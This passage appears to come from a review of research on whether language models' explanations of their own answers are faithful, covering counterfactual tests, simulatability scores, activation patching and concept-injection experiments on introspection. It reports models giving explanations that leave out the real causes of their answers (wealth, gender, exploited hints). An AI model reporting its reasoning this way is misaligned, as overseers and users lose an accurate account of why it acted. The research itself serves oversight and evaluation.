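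One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to say who is generally incompetent, or that this is undetermined. The table shows each concept's effect and the share of explanations that cited it.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
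|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and gave the ambiguity of the question as its reason. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help, even though the question was just as ambiguous. Mentioning wealth seems to have made the model cautious, probably because of safety training. That caution may be good, but the model's explanation left it out.

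GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though its explanations hardly ever mentioned wealth, which had a considerable effect on its answers. Precision and recall show the omission more clearly. If an effect above 0.1 counts as a cause, GPT-3.5's answers had two causes and its explanations cited one, for a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/2. GPT-4o's answers had one cause and its explanations cited something else, so it scored 0 on both. The 0.1 cut-off is arbitrary, but precision and recall distinguish leaving out a cause from inventing one, which a single correlation can't do.

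Matton and colleagues measured the faithfulness of three models' explanations on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 on social bias and 0.50 on the medical questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62 and 0.30, and GPT-4o scored 0.56 and 0.34. It would be surprising if GPT-3.5, the oldest model, were the most faithful, and the evidence for it is weak because the 90% intervals overlap. On social bias, they were 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

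The individual cases are more convincing. One medical question was about the long-term treatment of a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never cited it and always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

Changing one concept at a time can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same answer. In the Ned Kelly review, "awful" and "worst" might each appear to have no effect, because deleting one leaves the other. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticises single-concept edits for the related reason that concepts can interact. It also reports that such edits to breast cancer records produced medically inconsistent patients. A model's answer about a patient who could not exist may reveal little about how it treats real ones.

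### Do these tests measure only consistency?

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that tests like these measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they only compare some of a model's outputs with others. A model could pass even if it used quite different processes to produce its answers and its explanations.

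Madsen and colleagues concede part of this. If a model imitates people well enough, both when it labels a review and when it edits one, its edits will flip its labels even if it has no access to its own workings. Human annotators' word choices did as well as the models', which also suggests that good results don't require such access.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. Scores run from −1 to 1. They highlighted scores of 0.10 or more as high, which suggests that the match was usually loose. They acknowledge that CC-SHAP, too, is a measure of self-consistency. It estimates contributions from how the model's outputs change when the input is altered, so it doesn't look inside the model.

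The objection holds for the steps a model took to reach its answer, but goes too far when applied to the factors that changed the answer. If a researcher adds a professor's opinion to the question, changes nothing else, and the answer reliably switches, then the opinion changed the answer, however the model works inside. An explanation that omits the opinion is unfaithful. But if the explanation is that the model first ruled out B and then compared A with C, changing the question can't show whether the model took those steps, or in what order. Checking that would require measurements inside the model.

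### Will models stop falling for hints?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a different problem, which it calls the vanishing signal. Planted hints are useful only if they mislead the model into changing its answer. As models improve, fewer hints will do this, so researchers will have fewer cases to study. The paper quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

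If hints change 2% of the answers to 500 questions, only ten cases are left for measuring how often the model admits using the hint. If it does so in five of them, the 95% confidence interval for its admission rate runs from 24% to 76%.

Hints still changed models' answers in 2026, at least for models with downloadable weights. In Young's study, hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model, and Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newest, was the most easily swayed. In the study by Gema and colleagues, 43% to 58% of answers followed the user's apparent preference. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each scenario came with clues for both sides, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would match about half. The researchers counted only scenarios in which the model had taken no firm position without a clue, but it could still have been leaning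 one way.

Training can also make models more dependent on hints. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were usually reliable. As training went on, it followed wrong hints more often but seldom mentioned them. According to Young, Anthropic's 2025 study similarly found that models that learned to exploit hints during training mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

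Better models also won't necessarily become immune to every kind of influence. A model that knows the right answer to a chemistry question can ignore a misleading professor, but a question about refugee policy has no agreed answer, so a user's politics may sway even a very capable model. Concept-effect tests avoid the problem of immunity because they don't need to fool the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes another method that avoids it, which tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

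## Can an explanation be scored by how well it predicts the model's behaviour?

If a model explains that it rejected a loan application because the applicant had just started a job, a reader will expect it to approve a similar applicant who has been in their job for years. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers, with or without its explanation. To measure what the explanation contributes, researchers have the observer predict the model's answer to a changed input, first without the explanation and then with it.

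### Predictions that come true

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was sensible, but it would mislead a reader into expecting the same answer about pork belly, which GPT-4 said isn't hard to find there.

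Their test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write six to ten related questions that the explanation might settle.
3. An observer, usually a person, decides what answer the explanation implies for each one, and discards the questions for which it implies nothing.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the predictions.

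This gives two scores:

Simulation precision = predictions that match the model's answers / all predictions

Simulation generality = 1 − average similarity between the predictable questions

"Precision" here does not involve a reference list. An explanation has higher generality when it applies to more varied questions. For example, "Humans do not eat meat" would imply answers to a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not eat pork", though most of those answers would presumably be wrong.

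On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the researchers made a model defend the answer it had rejected, precision fell to 38%, so the test can detect a bad explanation. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (about 0.02, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People's plausibility ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38, so noisy ratings can't explain the result. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable.

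Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well observers would have done without the explanations, so some of that 80% may have come from the questions alone. Predictions can also depend on knowledge that the explanation doesn't provide. In an example from Chen and colleagues, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* discusses, a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The observer must then predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation shows that the model compares weights, but not what it believes a dollar bill weighs. A dollar bill weighs 1 gram, but if the model has that figure wrong, the prediction will fail even though the explanation was faithful.

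### Changing one or two details

Mayne, Kang and colleagues designed the test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to avoid both problems. They took most of their questions from tables of records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank customers and employees who might leave their jobs. They turned each record into a short description and a question with two possible answers, such as whether the patient has heart disease. For each record, they found others in the same table that differed in at most two features, such as age group and cholesterol. The observer needs little outside knowledge to compare such similar cases, and records found this way are unlikely to describe an impossible patient.

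A seventh set contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. The test used 1,000 pairs from each set, for a total of 7,000. A program generated the dilemmas, and the employee records are also synthetic.

Five language models served as observers, or predictors: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each predictor saw the original question, the answer and the changed question, and predicted the new answer with and without the explanation. The score is:

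Normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, they gain 8 percentage points. The normalized gain is this improvement divided by the 30% they originally got wrong, or 0.27. If they had started at 90%, the same 8 points would have given 0.8. A normalized gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means the explanations made the predictions worse. Because it measures only the net change, an explanation that corrects 12 predictions and spoils 4 gets the same score as one that corrects 8 and spoils none.

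### Results for 18 models

The researchers tested 18 models from five families, including some of the leading models of January 2026. Every model's explanations helped on average, with normalized gains from 11% to 37%. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
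| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Larger models did not reliably explain themselves better. Scores rose with each increase in size within the Qwen 3 family, but the small Gemma 3 4B scored highest overall (36.5%), and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, but that size stops mattering once a model is moderately capable. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

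The averages also hide large differences between subjects. The normalized gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30%, so predictors would have done better without its explanations.

The paper calls an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, which happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. That label is a little strong, because the count includes any cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

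In one of these cases, a self-driving car with failed brakes could continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that staying on course is "generally preferred over swerving" into pedestrians. The researchers then swapped the genders, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. It had spared the women both times, but its explanation never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, after citing a principle against taking "active measures" to harm people. Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but it is unlikely that both models would reverse in the same direction by chance.

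### Explanations borrowed from another model

Any sensible explanation might have helped the predictors, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They also excluded predictors from the explainer's own family.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, whereas Claude cited her low salary and junior position for her age and degree. In the changed version, where she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors predicted both models' new answers correctly when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers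 swapped the explanations.

In all five families, a model's own explanations beat the borrowed ones, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. For the GPT-5 family, normalized gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, so the borrowed explanations provided 88% of the benefit. For the other families, they provided 91% to 95%.

The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the comparison was fairly easy for the first model to win, because the other model was explaining its own answer. Nobody had asked it to explain the first model or shown it that model's answers to other questions. An outsider who had studied a thousand of GPT-5.2's answers might explain the model better than it explains itself.

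Even if the advantage is real, it doesn't have to come from introspection. Mayne and colleagues point out in an online summary that models may have learned facts about themselves during training. Some models could also have drawn on their written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models don't produce any and still had an advantage.

### Right predictions from a wrong explanation

The test is based on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do. But an explanation that helps predict behaviour isn't necessarily faithful, because it may not identify the cause of that behaviour.

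An explanation can score well even if it names a factor the model never used. For example, a bank's model might decide only by postcode but explain a refusal by citing the applicant's low savings. People in richer postcodes tend to have more savings, so among 100 similar applicants, 45 might differ from the original in both postcode and savings, 45 in neither, and 10 in just one. The model's answer changes whenever the postcode differs. An observer who believes the explanation expects the answer to change whenever savings differ, and is right about 90 of the 100 applicants. If the observer would have been right about 70 without the explanation, the normalized gain is 20/30, or 0.67, which is far higher than any of the 18 models scored.

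The error shows up only in the ten applicants who differ in one factor. Such applicants can be rare in cases drawn from real records, because the factors tend to occur together. Changing only the postcode would reveal the error at once, but this risks creating unrealistic cases.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* defends prediction as a standard by comparing it with SHAP and LIME, similar tools that fit a simple model to a complicated one's behaviour on similar inputs. The paper argues that people mostly use explanations to learn how a model will treat similar cases. This defence works for someone who only needs forecasts, such as a bank employee estimating how many applications the model will approve. But an applicant needs to know what to change. If an explanation cites her savings when the model actually relies on her postcode, she could build up her savings and still be refused.

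The comparison with explanations borrowed from other models is a better reply, because it shows that the predictors gained information specific to the model. But it doesn't show that the factor cited in an explanation caused the decision. If the bank's model always cited savings and other models cited income, its own explanations could lead to better predictions even if savings didn't affect its decisions.

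A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, either, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again, and no explanation could fully predict that variation. To measure the effect, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the changed questions repeatedly. A predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have had a normalized gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The two models' actual scores were about 35%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

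### Who is doing the predicting?

The main result held up in several other checks. Scores stayed about the same when the researchers reworded the prompts, and the five predictors largely agreed on how to rank the 18 models (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1). Explanations written for the user, which averaged 135 words, helped more than chains of thought, which averaged 722 words. The score fell as the cases became less similar, as expected if an explanation mainly describes how a model treats cases like the one it was given.

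But the size of the gain depended heavily on the predictor. The three weaker predictors were right 65% to 68% of the time without explanations and gained 11 to 12 points with them. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash started at 78% to 79% and gained only about 5 points. The difference remains after normalizing, with gains of 33% to 36% for the weaker predictors and about 23% to 24% for the stronger ones. The best models of late 2026 might gain even less.

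The weaker predictors also wrongly predicted a change 30% to 39% of the time when the model's answer had stayed the same. Reading the explanation roughly halved this error. An explanation could do that just by making the original answer sound firm, which may be why borrowed explanations worked nearly as well.

People seem to benefit much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of 14 answers in 700 that could easily be chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

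Language models gained far more in the same study, about 31 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. People gained 6 points on questions with added background facts but lost 2 on questions written by GPT-3.5. Hong and Roth conclude that the choice of questions is part of the measurement, and they don't claim that explanations that help prediction are faithful.

A language model can also predict another model's output well by solving the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The explanations came from outside tools and another language model, so they weren't self-explanations. Without any explanations or examples, the predictors matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several sets of texts.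 The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so always giving the correct answer would have scored only 50%. The predictors evidently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations usually improved their predictions only slightly.

One remedy is to hide the names of the categories behind labels such as "Class_1", so that predictors have to learn from the explanations. But then the best score went to a sham explanation that only revealed which label stood for which category. Poché and colleagues recommend that such tests include a sham like this, several predictors, and more cases in which the classifier is wrong.

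Normalized simulatability gain partly avoids the problem, because it subtracts how well the predictor does without the explanation. But a good explanation would still look useless if the predictor solved each case on its own and made little use of the explanation. Poché and colleagues used fairly small predictors that didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently.

### Explanations of longer answers

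Nobody can predict a whole news summary word for word, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into small pieces and checked how many held for a new input. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explained that a summary should include the key event, annotators checked whether its summary of a different article included that article's key event.

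The pieces held 81% to 89% of the time for news summaries, compared with 51% to 59% for medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a model can summarise most articles in the same way, whereas one new detail can transform medical advice. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if they mention a new high-caffeine supplement, it might tell them to stop taking the supplement.

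The gap may be smaller than it looks, because GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news. The researchers argue that the low medical score must reflect the model's behaviour, because it rose to 100% when they gave the model its own explanation to follow. That shows the method can detect a match, but a badly split explanation could still lower the score in the ordinary test. The high score for news is also less impressive than it seems, because most readers would expect a summary to include the key event without any explanation, and the method doesn't subtract what they could have guessed.

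### Training models to score higher

Developers can also use prediction as a training target. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models when their chains of thought helped a second model predict their answers to changed questions. The training worked much better with planted hints than with ordinary changes, such as replacing "most" with "least", where it raised the second model's accuracy by only about 2 points. They also found that larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before this training.

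In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had much more success with a narrower task. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to write rules describing which requests it would refuse, and trained it to make those rules match its behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash then used the rules to predict Llama's responses to 400 borderline requests. Training raised the normalized gain from −0.09 to 0.81.

The trained model's rules covered whole categories of requests, and the predictor had to foresee only whether the model would refuse, so this result doesn't mean that it explains itself more than twice as well as GPT-5.2. The training also needed safeguards against empty rules. Without these safeguards, models often drifted towards claiming to follow the principle "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour and predicts very little.

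Pres and colleagues also tried the opposite, training the model's behaviour to match its rules. Attacks designed to get harmful answers then succeeded 0.5% of the time instead of 15%, but the normalized gain fell to −0.29. They attribute the fall to the training changing the responses without improving the rules. The formula can also produce large negative scores when a model is easy to predict. If a predictor is right 95% of the time without a rule and 94% with it, the score is −0.01/0.05, or −0.2.

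## Can measurements inside the model supply the right answer?

Changing a question can show what influenced a model's answer, but not the steps the model took to reach it. To check the model's explanation of those steps, researchers need to know something about its internals beforehand. They can get this knowledge by measuring the effect of changing part of the model's internal state, training the model to have preferences they chose, or inserting a concept into its internal state while it runs. They then ask the model about what they measured, trained or inserted, and compare its answer with what they know.

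### Overwriting part of the model's state

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or piece of a word. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues used it like this:

1. The model reads "Paris is the capital of", with a list of permitted answers, and outputs "France".
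2. The model reads the same sentence about Rome, and the researchers save its activations.
3. They run the Paris sentence again, but at one word, and in one quarter of the layers, they overwrite the activations with an average of those from the Rome sentence.
4. The output either stays the same or changes, for example to "Italy".

This outcome is the reference answer. The researchers then give a copy of the model the Paris sentence, the saved activation and its position, and train it to predict, in a fixed form, whether the output would change to "Italy" or remain "France". They test it on new cases.

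They also used input ablation, which is deleting part of the input. Here the deleted part was a planted hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer sees only the question with the hint and has to predict what the model answers without the hint.

Three scores compare the predictions with the outcomes:

- Exact match is the share of predictions that are right about both whether the output changes and what it will be.
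- Has-changed F1 covers only whether the output changes. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for "changed" and one for "unchanged".
- Content match is the share of predictions that name the right output.

Averaging the two F1 scores penalises an explainer for always making the same prediction. Removing the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer in 929 of 1,395 test cases, so an explainer that always predicted a change would be right 67% of the time, but its average score, the has-changed F1, would be only 40%.

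The table shows how well three explainers predicted the outcomes for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

| Explainer | Patching: exact match | Patching: has-changed F1 | Patching: content match | Ablation: exact match | Ablation: has-changed F1 | Ablation: content match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
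| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |

Without training, Qwen was nearly useless at this. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time.

The trained Qwen also did better than a Llama model trained on the same facts about Qwen. Llama in turn did better than Qwen when Llama was the model being explained, with an exact match of 48.6% for patching and 63.8% for ablation, compared with Qwen's 41.7% and 56.7%. This suggests that Qwen didn't do better in the first comparison just because it learns better. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, meaning they can use information about themselves that other models lack.

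Their third task suggests that a closely related model can explain a model as well as the model itself can. The explainers described what kinds of text activate particular internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge model compared the descriptions with published ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, and the older Llama-3-8B, whose activations are very similar, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 74.1 at best, and Qwen scored 70.3.

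The published descriptions were also unreliable as an answer key. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and attributed only about 27 of the zeros to clear mistakes by the explainer. In roughly 43 cases, the published description was vague or wrong. For instance, the explainer correctly described one feature as responding to phrases that mark contrasts, such as "rather than", but the published description was about technical and computational terms.

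### Self-knowledge or knowledge of the test?

An explainer could score well by learning how such experiments usually turn out. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained Qwen again without the saved activation. Its exact-match score on patching fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, even though it had no direct information about what the researchers had inserted.

The published counts for Llama show how an explainer could predict whether the output changed without any self-knowledge. Overwriting the end of the subject ("Paris") in the earliest layers changed the output in 449 of 478 test cases. Overwriting the words "is the capital of" in the next block of layers did so in only 54 of 389. On these counts, a rule that always predicted the usual outcome in the training data for each kind of word and block of layers would have a has-changed F1 of about 82%, higher than the 77.5% that Llama scored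 even when trained with the activation. But the rule couldn't supply the new output, and it would help any explainer equally, so it doesn't account for the advantage a model has in explaining itself.

For the hint questions, that advantage has a simpler explanation. The correct prediction always includes the answer Qwen gives without the hint. Qwen can find that answer by ignoring the hint and answering the question, and it will usually give the same answer again, whereas Llama will often choose a different one. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, call this strategy self-simulation and consider it a very limited kind of introspection, because a model can compute what it would do without knowing why.

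The advantage also doesn't appear everywhere. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how each of them would behave, using prompts from real conversations.

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

A trained explainer might also only repeat what its training examples taught it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier study, found a way to test for this.

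Training changes a model's behaviour, so by the end, the training examples describe an older version of the model. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) examined the cases where the old and new behaviour differed. The explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hint questions, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. They followed the new behaviour only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without that constraint, they matched the old behaviour better.

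This is good evidence that the explainers weren't repeating their training examples. It doesn't rule out self-simulation, since a model that simulates itself will simulate its current version.

### Preferences the researchers chose

Plunkett and colleagues wanted models to report why they made a choice, as well as what they would choose. They invented 100 shoppers, each buying one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between condos. Each shopper had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, such as ceiling height. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old, on 50 of each shopper's choices without stating the weights.

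The researchers then had the models make new choices and calculated the weights that best explained those choices. They asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighting each attribute, so the models couldn't look back at their choices. The models also couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that the choices revealed.

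| Weights and stage of training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted weights, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Models' existing weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Models' existing weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

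These reports are numbers, so the study has no hit rate or false-alarm rate. The original models serve a similar purpose to a false-alarm test, because they show that guessing hardly works. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since it means the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the real ones. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

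A model can also act on a preference long before it can report it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeats the experiment with Qwen3-32B. Early in training, the model's choices already correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose according to the planted weights but never learned to report them accurately.

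Even an accurate report of a preference may not depend on that preference. Training on Macbeth's choices could separately teach the model to choose quiet condos and to describe Macbeth as someone who likes quiet. In that case, erasing the preference would leave the description unchanged. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing, and Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that it could explain their own results.

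The paper's best evidence against it is in the last two rows of the table, where training on reports made the models more accurate about weights that nobody had planted. Planted weights were slightly easier to report, but the gap was small after training. Common sense could have helped the models report the unplanted weights, though. A model that prefers large condos because most people do can also guess that it has this preference.

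### Placing a concept in the model's state

Morris and Plunkett exempt one kind of experiment from their objection, because it changes the model's state only while the model is running and so can't have trained it to give a particular report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models in this way:

1. Ask the model to tell you about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average for other words. What remains represents the concept of bread.
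2. Explain to the model that researchers may inject a thought, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. In some trials, add the recorded pattern to the model's activations at one layer. In the others, add nothing.
4. Have another model grade the replies.

Two rates summarise the results:

Hit rate = injections that the model reports / all trials with an injection

False-alarm rate = trials without an injection in which the model reports one / all trials without an injection

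Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, named the concept, and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, so its real false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. In one failure, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

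Later studies used models with downloadable weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports results for Gemma 3 27B, and *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) covers models that also process images.

| Model | Reports an injection | Reports it and names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B before chat training | about 40% | – | 42.3% |
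| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3.3% | 0% |

A hit rate is informative only when compared with the false-alarm rate, as the second row shows. Before its chat training, Gemma reported an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one.

A small false-alarm rate can also matter a great deal outside the laboratory, where injections may be rare. With Gemma's refusals suppressed, about 90% of its reports of an injection are correct if half of all trials contain one, but only about 8% are correct if one trial in 100 does.

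Hit rates depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model reported 0.3% of them by default, but 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Chat training may teach models to deny having thoughts, so a low hit rate may reflect that training more than an inability to detect the concepts. Such training would also explain why suppressing refusals helped Gemma so much.

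### What are the models detecting?

An injection might simply push a model towards saying yes. To check, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking Claude unrelated questions whose answer was no, and it didn't say yes any more often. Small models failed a similar check in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026). Injections made them lean towards yes as much when asked whether the Moon is made of green cheese as when asked about the injection.

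Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence than it seems, because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" whatever the question. Qwen3-VL-8B named the concept in 3.3% of trials when asked about its thoughts, but in 8.7% when only the injection was steering its words. It still reported 61% of concept injections, compared with 9% of random ones. The models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) had no false alarms in 80 trials, but when they detected an injection they often guessed the wrong concept, commonly "apple". They seem to have detected something unusual without being able to identify it.

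Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this is all the experiments show. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the ordinary test, often reported these as injections too. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection.

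*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers some evidence for a more substantial ability. It traces detection in Gemma to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch off later features that would otherwise produce a "no". So detection in Gemma is more than a push towards "yes". But Singh and colleagues would also expect a general disturbance detector. They note that a simple rule could report altered activations whenever some number got too large, without representing anything about the model's thoughts. They conclude only that passing the ordinary test doesn't prove that models can introspect.

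### Beyond the quantity measured

These experiments verify only what the researchers measured or planted. Claude described one injected concept as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that such details may be invented. Patching shows what the model would output if activations for Rome replaced those for Paris, but it doesn't reveal every step that led the model to "France". The planted preferences are sums of five weights, and few real decisions are likely to be that simple. Lindsey also cautions that injection puts a model in a situation it would never meet in ordinary use.

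*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* tries to get past this limit by testing whether a report and a decision come from the same parts of the model. The researchers trained 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. They estimated how much each newly trained part of the model contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two patterns, which doesn't require knowing whether a report is true. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns.

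The method can't yet certify an individual model, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Some accurate reporters had low similarity scores, and the researchers suggest that these may be "correct confabulators", whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe. The researchers also had to test the method on preferences they already knew, so we don't yet know whether it works for the explanations that people most need to check.

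## What can expert reviewers judge, and can a language model replace them?

Most teams that build a self-explaining system ask someone to read and rate its explanations, rather than planting preferences in the system or measuring its internal state. How useful the ratings are depends on who gives them.

### Four kinds of reviewer

Suppose a version of VERA could explain individual simulations. In one simulation, a programming error stops the grass from growing, and the rabbits starve. When a student asks why the rabbits died out, VERA answers that the foxes ate them faster than they could breed.

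An ecologist would probably approve of this answer, because foxes can kill rabbits. The student would find it clear. The developer might check it against how the simulation is supposed to work and not suspect an error. An outside engineer with access to the code could rerun the simulation without foxes and see that the rabbits die anyway.

| Reviewer | Can judge | Is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
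| The system's developer | Accuracy and completeness about the design, and faithfulness if they check logs or rerun the case | Faults they don't know about, and what confuses a newcomer |
| An outside engineer with the code | Accuracy about what the program does, and faithfulness by the same checks | Why the designers made their choices, and what users need |
| A subject expert | Whether the statements about the subject are true, and whether important ones are missing | Whether the system used any of them |
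| A user | Whether the explanation is clear and convincing, and whether it helped | Errors, omissions and invented reasons |

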